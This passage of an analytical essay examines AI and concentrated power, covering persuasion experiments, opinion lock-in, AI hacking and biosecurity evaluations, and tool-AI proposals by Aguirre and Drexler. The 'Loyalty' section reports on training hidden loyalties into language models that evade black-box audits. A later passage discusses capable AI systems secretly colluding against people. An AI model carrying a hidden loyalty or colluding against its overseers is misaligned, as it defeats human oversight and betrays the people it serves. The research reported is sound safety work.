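Compared with that group, ordinary recruits moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved it by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

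The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A propagandist could therefore gain an advantage by producing more arguments than his opponents, even if his arguments were no better.

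In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of this wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rate their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

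These experiments have a large gap as evidence about political control, because participants were paid to sit through the conversation and nobody argued the other side. In a free election, both parties could use AI, and many voters would close the chat. A government that silenced its opponents and put its own chatbot on every telephone would face neither problem, and it could repeat the message daily. Whether repetition would make the effect last is unknown, and is probably the most important question for lock-in. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that when everyone has equal access to the best models, the companies that build them still gain influence, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

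### Opinion without a persuader

Chatbots might narrow the range of people's opinions even if nobody intended it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which people tell a model what they think, developers train the next version on what they said, and people then hear their own views from what they take to be an independent source. People therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the model. In the paper, "lock-in" means that beliefs become dominant and hard to change, which is a narrower idea than a locked-in society.

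In one mathematical model, *n* people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *b*. Each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back, the recycled confidence is multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If the product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors eventually outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after fifty round trips the recycled confidence is nearly 14,000 times as strong as at the start.

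This threshold seems too easy to cross, since weights of 0.002 would be enough with a million users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give a source less weight as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users would counteract the effect. The mathematics also assumes that people never realise the AI has been learning from them.

They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played citizens and another played an authority that summarised the citizens' views back to them. Opinion converged near one extreme on all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum. But the researchers had told the citizens how far to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. The simulation shows that the loop can work under favourable conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the loop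 works on people.

To study real behaviour, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages, and looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

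The causal claim is weak because it requires that nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the switch. A new version may be better at some tasks, for example, and people may start asking it about those. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. People's messages can also cover a narrower range of subjects without their beliefs changing, let alone changing in a way they couldn't reverse.

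### Loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a hidden loyalty into language models that are small by current standards (1.5 to 32 billion parameters). Auditors then looked for the loyalty with varying amounts of help, from a general warning about hidden objectives to the name of the beneficiary. As the title indicates, such a loyalty can escape auditors who see only a model's answers.

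The loyalty was far less dependable than a conspirator would need. In hand checks of twenty cases per model, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 percent of cases for the smallest model, 50 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 40 percent for the largest. With so few cases, 40 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. The smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts in 70 percent of cases before it had any loyalty training, so part of what looks like loyalty may be a weak model's tendency to go along with almost anything.

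Open loyalty also needs work. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training AI agents to protect a declared client's interests against opponents who try to get information out of them. Making the agents more generally capable didn't make them loyal in this sense. Practice against opponents helped, but keeping a secret and resisting manipulation were separate skills. Each practice episode was a single reply, whereas a dictator's software would have to stay loyal through months of events it wasn't trained for.

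### What is still missing

Police can already use AI to suppress protest, and chatbots can already out-argue almost anyone in writing. Work on hidden loyalty is at a much earlier stage, and the models are small and unreliable. The military uses AI for real staff work, but the department's order implies that it thought it could manage without its leading supplier's model after six months, presumably with help from competitors. Chatbots may also affect the variety of public opinion, but nobody has yet established that they do.

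AI cannot yet replace most soldiers and officials, but there are small signs of movement in that direction. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits took desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrol officers while leaving people to examine its output and make arrests.

Replacing an army would require machines that can fight without supervision, and Anthropic says current models aren't reliable enough for that. The company has an interest in appearing responsible, but saying this also carried a financial risk. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the company warned the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars. Agents that can take over some office work may arrive sooner than robot infantry.

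## Can weaker AI protect people from mass-casualty attacks and war?

Supporters of a limited path fear tyranny, but they also fear mass death from three main causes: a pandemic started with an engineered virus, a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals, and a war that escalates because AI moves faster than the people in charge. Ageing and ordinary disease kill far more people every year, but those deaths bear on the harm done by waiting rather than on defence against attack.

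Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a general answer in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and be more careful with the rest. He prefers defences that work without a central authority. An air filter in a school protects children without anyone having to watch them, so this approach would also avoid some of the danger of tyranny. None of these technologies obviously needs superintelligence. Whether they would be enough depends partly on how quickly attackers are improving.

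### Attacks on computers

The best measurements of AI hacking ability come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. The model also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend.

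AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the network and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

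A real attack would be harder in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a badly configured router let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also says the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

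Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) attributes insecure software mostly to economics. Companies earn money from new features and little from fixing bugs, and a hospital or city hall can't afford someone to install every update and watch the network all night. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies can do both, and even a small charity can have AI maintain and monitor its systems. In the longer term, AI could prove mathematically that important programs meet their specifications. Barak accepts that attackers may gain in the short run because they may adopt the technology sooner.

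On 21 October 2026, the foundation behind PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use, announced two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004, but nobody could make one work until researchers tried with AI. The foundation had promised a fix for later that day, but the details leaked more than 12 hours before it was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, and several European governments took their websites offline. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

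Defenders had found these flaws first, as Barak would hope, but they had trouble with the repairs. Volunteers did much of the work, their patch didn't cover older versions of PHP, and attackers can learn where to look from every announcement. Attackers used to need weeks or months to turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI can now do it in hours, according to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that some of the biggest software providers and projects now disclose about 600 critical flaws in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that governments may have to repair other people's servers, which would give them considerable new power over private computers.

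The experts whom Reuters interviewed disagreed about whether a wave of successful attacks would follow. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, said that AI tends to find exotic flaws that criminals would struggle to use. But criminals are already exploiting other flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes one who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and an experiment in which researchers needed 28 minutes and about $6 of AI time to develop working attacks on supermarket refrigerator systems. Breaking into an office network is still far from killing thousands of people, which might require keeping a power grid down for weeks. But Barak's argument is weakest for old industrial equipment, because an AI guarding the equipment can't install an update that the manufacturer never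 wrote.

Defenders have a head start as long as the best models are available only through their developers, who can refuse criminals access. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If that pattern continues, anyone will be able to run a model like Mythos Preview long before every hospital has repaired the security flaws it can find.

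A limit on AI capability could help defenders secure their software. If the best model anyone could use stayed the same for ten years, defenders could use it to find and fix flaws repeatedly, until an attacker with the same model would find few new ones. When models keep improving, each one finds flaws that the last one missed, and defenders have to start again. The limit would help only if it also applied to attackers and if new software added flaws more slowly than defenders removed them.

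### Engineered pandemics

Barak is less sure that defence has the advantage in biology. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which is one reason such attacks have been so rare. The main empirical question is how far AI can replace the skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI models. Nobody taught either group any biology. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces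 of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its published genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

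This is some evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a substantial one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models tested are also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went through the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. These errors were part of what stopped the novices, and models from 2026 make fewer of them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

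Other work suggests that lack of practical skill may be a weaker obstacle than it sounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Automation could make some of those unnecessary. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments. However, people built it, supplied the chemicals and dealt with equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Obtaining dangerous material and spreading a disease unnoticed would remain difficult, and Hong and colleagues' trial tested neither. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project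 by itself.

A limit on general AI would leave part of this danger in place. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised genome models to design complete viruses that infect and kill bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such models are narrow, and a lightweight one can be enough, so they would still be available under such a limit.

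Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This stops an attacker before he has a virus, but only if every supplier does it, and the comparison may miss a virus that nobody has seen before. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

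If prevention fails, early warning matters a great deal. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything growing exponentially, even if they don't recognise it. When infections double every four days, a warning three weeks earlier comes when about 38 times fewer people are infected. Early warning and faster vaccines are the first aims of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*.

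Clean air works against viruses that nobody has identified. Filters remove airborne particles, and some kinds of ultraviolet light inactivate the viruses those particles carry. Neither has to be perfect, because several partial measures can stop an outbreak together. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and clean air, masks and early isolation each cut transmission by 40 percent. No single measure would stop the outbreak, but together they reduce transmission to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, of its original level. Each person then infects about 0.65 others, and the outbreak dies out. With a virus as contagious as measles, each person would infect about fifteen others without these measures and more than three with them, so the outbreak would continue. People would then need stronger measures or a vaccine.

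The research organisation RAND, quoted in Hindustan Times, says that no single safeguard is enough and that countries need several layers, from restricting access to dangerous tools to responding after an attack. Barak likewise treats a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to delay the danger, because open models keep improving. Hardly any of these measures need AI beyond the present level, and filters and lamps don't need AI at all. Biology is therefore a good case for the claim that weaker technology can meet the danger, but somebody has to pay for equipment in millions of buildings before an attack has justified the expense.

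### War

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the report was real. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. AI could leave even less time for such decisions by finding targets and planning strikes faster, and a government that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of an attack may let software decide when to use them. Someone who broke into a nuclear command system could also cause a false alarm or hide a real attack.

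AI tools could help too. Better analysis of sensor data might have helped identify Petrov's false alarm, and tools that check satellite photographs make treaties easier to verify. But d/acc is less straightforward in war than in medicine, because a defence can encourage an attack. A country with an excellent missile shield can strike first with less fear of retaliation, so its rival may want to strike before the shield is ready. Governments decide whether a person makes the decision to launch. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement needed no new technology, though verifying it might. The evidence here is much weaker than in the other two cases, because researchers can't run randomised trials of nuclear crises.

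### Cheap recipes for catastrophe

The case for the defences described so far depends on there being some affordable protection against most attacks. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a reason to doubt this. As people understand nature better, small groups gain more power to do harm. Eventually someone may discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and inexpensive procedure that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Examples would include an easily made pandemic or a cheap antimatter bomb.

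Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks this is weak reassurance. A few decades before Hiroshima, hardly anyone suspected that bringing two lumps of metal together in the right way could destroy a city. He believes that under present institutions people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery. Making AI obedient wouldn't solve this, because the danger that concerns Nielsen comes from how much power a technology confers, whoever or whatever controls it. An obedient system could do enormous damage if it belonged to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons to kill nearly everyone.

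Whether a discovery is disastrous also depends on what else exists at the time. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, so it helps to build the defence first, which is also the reasoning behind d/acc. But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. Self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop might be an example. The only protection against such recipes would be to stop people from developing the science that leads to them.

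Nielsen doesn't argue in detail that people will discover recipes for ruin, because he thinks doing so would mean conveying an entire scientific culture and would take far longer than the rest of his essay. He attributes the disagreement largely to training, since physicists and chemists, unlike most economists, have a feeling for how much may still be undiscovered in the physical world. He also points out that a detailed argument is hard to get because anyone who could describe a recipe convincingly would have good reason to keep quiet. That is a fair point, but convincing descriptions would also be missing if there were no recipes to find, so their absence shouldn't make anyone much more confident that recipes exist.

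Even so, his argument raises a problem for both sides. People who want superintelligence have to explain why much faster discovery would not also bring the worst discoveries sooner. The limited path has the same problem at a slower pace, because AI tools for biology and physics also deepen understanding. Going slower gives people time to build defences where they are possible. But if some recipes are dominant, it only postpones the problem unless governments also restrict particular lines of research.

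### Weak AI and other people's AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a weak, safe AI can't protect anyone from dangerous AI built by somebody else. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world with AI about two years after the first group can. To end the danger, he says, a careful group needs a "pivotal act", a single step that prevents everyone else from building a lethal system.

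His example is to destroy all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on, with microscopic machines. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power such an act requires. He argues that any AI with that much power could kill everyone if its designers made a mistake. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak for the task. He adds that people can't do the task themselves either, because others with similar power oppose them.

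This is hard to answer if a single AI has to solve the problem by force. Better software security and clean air wouldn't stop a rival from training a superintelligence. But governments can inspect data centres and control the sale of chips, which no AI company can do alone. MIRI's *The Problem* itself says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. An agreement between governments could therefore replace the pivotal act. Weak AI could help, for instance by checking inspectors' reports or looking for hidden data centres in satellite photographs.

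Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply when he wrote that if all the powerful actors refrained, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. But he also thinks that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, so by his own account a long delay would be very valuable. His argument shows that weak AI can't make a delay permanent by itself, but most supporters of a limited path don't claim that it can. The larger difficulty is political. The Jakarta Post reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and hopes for a global agreement, but none exists yet.

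Barak hopes that good actors will have far more computing power than bad ones and will be able to use it to outwit them. Combined with the other layers of defence, this might make any one attack very unlikely to succeed, but attackers can keep trying. Suppose four independent defences each stop 80 percent of serious attempts. One attempt in 625 gets through all four, so with ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one success in fifty years is about 55 percent. A fifth, equally effective defence reduces that to about 15 percent. If cheap AI then raises the number of attempts to a hundred a year, the chance rises to about 80 percent. In practice the defences wouldn't be fully independent, because an AI good enough to help an attacker past one might also help with the next.

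Humanity could survive a pandemic or cyberattack because detection, clean air, vaccines and backups all limit the damage, and survivors can repair whatever failed. Combining many imperfect defences is therefore sensible against these dangers, unless someone finds one of Nielsen's dominant recipes. A misaligned superintelligence that had overpowered humanity would leave nobody to make repairs, so protection against it depends almost entirely on keeping the number of attempts to build superintelligence close to zero. This is most feasible while an attempt requires a huge data centre that inspectors can find, and it becomes harder as the cost falls.

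## What would be built instead of superintelligence?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. One of his objections was that its researchers had neglected an alternative to the dangerous machines they wrote about, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it works out the best route to the airport and shows it on a screen but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that a far more intelligent machine could work the same way. It would find the action that best serves some aim and explain the likely results and the alternatives, but it wouldn't carry out the action, as an agent would.

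Yudkowsky replied a month later that Google Maps is safe because its problem is small and its programmers know exactly what makes a route good. A plan to cure cancer would have countless consequences, and the machine would have to select which ones to show. To do that, it would need a model of what people care about, and building one was much of the original problem. People also can't sensibly approve a plan they don't understand. He thought tools could be useful, but that the hard work of making AI safe would remain.

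Language models have weakened the first part of this reply. A chatbot asked for a headache cure will usually warn about liver damage, though nobody wrote a rule telling it that people value their livers. The second part has held up better, because no program can check a plan for reorganising a health service the way a computer can check a proof of 17 million lines. Later designers have kept Karnofsky's idea that people should make the decisions, but they disagree about what to leave out of the machine.

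### Aguirre's tools

Aguirre would avoid building systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems with only one of these properties fairly freely, and systems with two under supervision. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can cut off a leg but, unlike the tiger, has no plans of its own.

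The appendices of Keep the Future Human sort AI systems into five risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long, practical tasks without much human supervision, as a self-driving car does. It is strongly general if it can do many things that nobody specifically trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4, a language model from 2023, only in generality. The developer of a system in the higher tiers would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

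| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
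| RT-4 | Above either limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limits in the last row are 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. A modern AI chip can do very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the second limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips at full speed. A computer running at that limit would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Both limits are high, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of the training limit.

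Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected the final system, including those that produced its training data. This prevents a company from evading the limit by training a small model on a large one's answers. If the large model took 2 × 10^27 operations to train and the small one took another 10^24, both would be over the limit, because the small model's total includes the operations used for the large one. He makes an exception for trial versions that people looked at and threw away.

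He would enforce the limits through the chips. In his example, the US government first asks companies to stop any training run that might cross the limit. Within a year, it requires them to register every run above 10^25 operations and requires chip manufacturers to build in controls. A linked group of chips capable of 10^18 operations per second, about a thousand chips at full speed, would regularly need permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Later, an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would receive the reports directly. It could lower the limits as algorithms improved, though that might not be enough.

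The limits on computing power would stop the largest systems, while liability would discourage dangerous designs below that size. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the ordinary American rule of negligence would require the hospital to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems strong in all three properties. He would also make it "joint and several", so the hospital could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

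A developer could return to the ordinary rule by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used no more than a tenth of the computing limits, or that it is safe and controllable. A company choosing between an agent that runs a hospital's computers and a program that advises the hospital's staff on changes would therefore have a financial reason to choose the program.

Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, offers a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes to strangers, but the developer doesn't collect the benefits that strangers get, so it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. A negligence rule can take both the harms and the benefits into account. The Future of Life Institute has argued for a more familiar rule. In *Against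 AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that courts should treat the most powerful models under the same product-liability law as cars and power tools. Developers say that law doesn't apply to them.

Liability of either kind works best for damage that a company can pay for. A firm worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so to its shareholders a catastrophe costing $5 trillion is no worse than one costing $50 billion. It could buy insurance, but nobody would insure the full amount. This is presumably why Aguirre also wants prohibitions.

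Aguirre is confident in the benefits of tools because physics and medicine already have researchers who would make enormous use of better ones. Several limited components, each far from AGI, could form a larger system whose steps people can follow. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. He suggests that the United States fund an "Apollo project" instead of racing to AGI. The project would rewrite insecure software, build controls into chips, and develop mathematical proofs that an AI system has properties such as a working off-switch.

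The demand for proof is the most ambitious part of the plan. Aguirre wants a guarantee to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and they could conceivably prove that software will obey a shutdown command. But to prove that a language model will never harm anyone, they would first need a mathematical definition of harm, which nobody has.

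The plan has also become more demanding since Aguirre published it in March 2025. He wrote then that tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. By his own definitions, the OpenAI models that spent hours breaking into AISI's hardest network look strong in all three properties, which would put them in the RT-3 tier, where a developer needs approval before training starts and a guarantee before release. Governments that adopted his tiers in late 2026 would therefore have to withdraw some existing systems until their developers met a standard that perhaps no general model can meet.

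### Aguirre on power, and his second essay

Aguirre thinks publishing AI models so that everybody has them would do less to counter concentrated power than many people hope, since free operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. Publishing them would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and he wants strong restrictions on which systems companies may publish.

Aguirre would spread ownership and benefits instead. Governments or non-profits could develop AI under public charters, much as Mozilla develops a web browser. Companies could pay the people whose writing and pictures they train on. A state could put part of its tax revenue from AI into a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. He also proposes AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a lawyer or trustee to put the client first. Such an assistant would be a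 capable negotiator for someone disputing an insurance bill.

These ideas would guard against a few enormous companies better than against a dictator. A president who has already captured the courts can ignore a fiduciary duty, and would probably welcome a national AI developer and a fund that holds shares in all the others. The tiers have a similar weakness. The facial recognition that Chinese police use to prevent protests is narrow software, so it would fall into one of the lower tiers, where national authorities decide what to require before anyone uses it. In China, those authorities are part of the government that runs the police.

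Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out principles that a coalition agreed on at a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They also oppose AI monopolies, legal personhood for AI, and systems designed to copy themselves or resist being switched off. One principle commits them to avoiding lock-in by saying that AI must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future, but the declaration gives no procedure for preventing this.

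Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI*, published in May 2026, is meant to supply the procedures. According to the launch text, reposted on the blog Donline (2026), it contains a scheme to tie responsibility to autonomy, oversight that grows with capability and risk, controls on computing power, and a description of competitive tool AI. Most of this develops the 2025 plan, but the range of dangers has changed. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* list four races: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, to automate their work, and to build superintelligence.

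The other three races can all weaken people without any superintelligence, so the newer essays are closer to the problem of gradual disempowerment. A company could comply with every computing limit and still sell a lonely teenager an artificial friend designed to keep him talking all night. Purpose-built tools would avoid some of this, because a program for learning French doesn't have to act as the user's best friend. But if customers prefer the friend, a law would have to overrule them or change what companies may sell.

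### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He observed that companies develop AI by gathering data, trying designs, training systems and testing them. He argued that AI could take over each of these jobs separately, so that the technology would improve itself without any single machine rewriting itself in pursuit of a goal.

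The result would be a large collection of services. Each would receive a task, a budget and a deadline, deliver a result and stop. One might translate contracts and another design bridges. Some would build new services when people needed them, so the collection could eventually do almost anything. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Unlike Aguirre, he set no limit on how capable the services could be. A bridge-designing service might be far better than any engineer, and the whole collection could amount to a superintelligence. He wanted to avoid building a single agent with aims of its own, which he thought was unnecessary.

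The development of a new antibiotic shows how this could work. Suppose a hospital research group wants a drug against a resistant bacterium.

1. A literature service reads everything published about the bacterium and lists twenty proteins that a drug might block. Microbiologists choose two.
2. A design service generates a million molecules that might fit those proteins and returns the best 200. It has no internet connection and no information about who is asking.
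3. A toxicity service from another supplier estimates which of the 200 would poison patients. Chemists choose 30 to make.
4. A synthesis service writes the recipes. Technicians follow them, then test the results on bacteria and later on animals. The researchers decide whether anything deserves a human trial.
5. A trial-design service proposes how many patients to recruit and what to measure. An ethics committee can reject or change the proposal.
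6. During the trial, a monitoring service looks for side effects. Doctors can stop the trial, and at the end the regulator decides whether anyone may sell the drug.

A single agent with the goal of getting an antibiotic approved would have a reason to make the toxicity results look better than they are. A toxicity service trained only to predict toxicity would not have that goal. The people at each stage would also have a question they can answer, instead of having to judge a thousand-page plan all at once.

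The separation helps only if the services make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 molecules are poisonous and the design service's filter misses a tenth of them, which leaves two. If the second supplier's service independently misses a tenth of those, an average of 0.2 poisonous molecules will get past both. But if both services were trained on the same faulty database, they may miss the same two molecules, and the chemists will trust those molecules more because both services passed them.

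Human decisions add little time here. Six committees that each take two weeks add three months to a process that often lasts ten years, most of it in trials. In cyber-defence the same arrangement could fail, because an attacker with an AI agent may need only hours. Drexler's design therefore suits medicine and engineering much better than it suits a contest with an opponent who has removed the human decisions.

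In a later essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he answered the objection that very capable systems would secretly cooperate against people. He argued that this would be difficult if developers gave the systems different training, different information and no shared memory, because one honest system could expose the rest. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023) he described an organisation in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and other systems carry out the steps under observation. Such an organisation can handle large projects that a single bounded service couldn't, but it also does much of what an agent does, so its safety depends heavily on people continuing to make the choices. The main doubt about every kind of tool is whether competition would push people to hand those choices to the systems.

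Even a perfectly bounded service, which does a narrow task and then stops, can be dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described altering such a service, a program for designing medicines, so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon would still take much more work.

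### Bengio's Scientist AI

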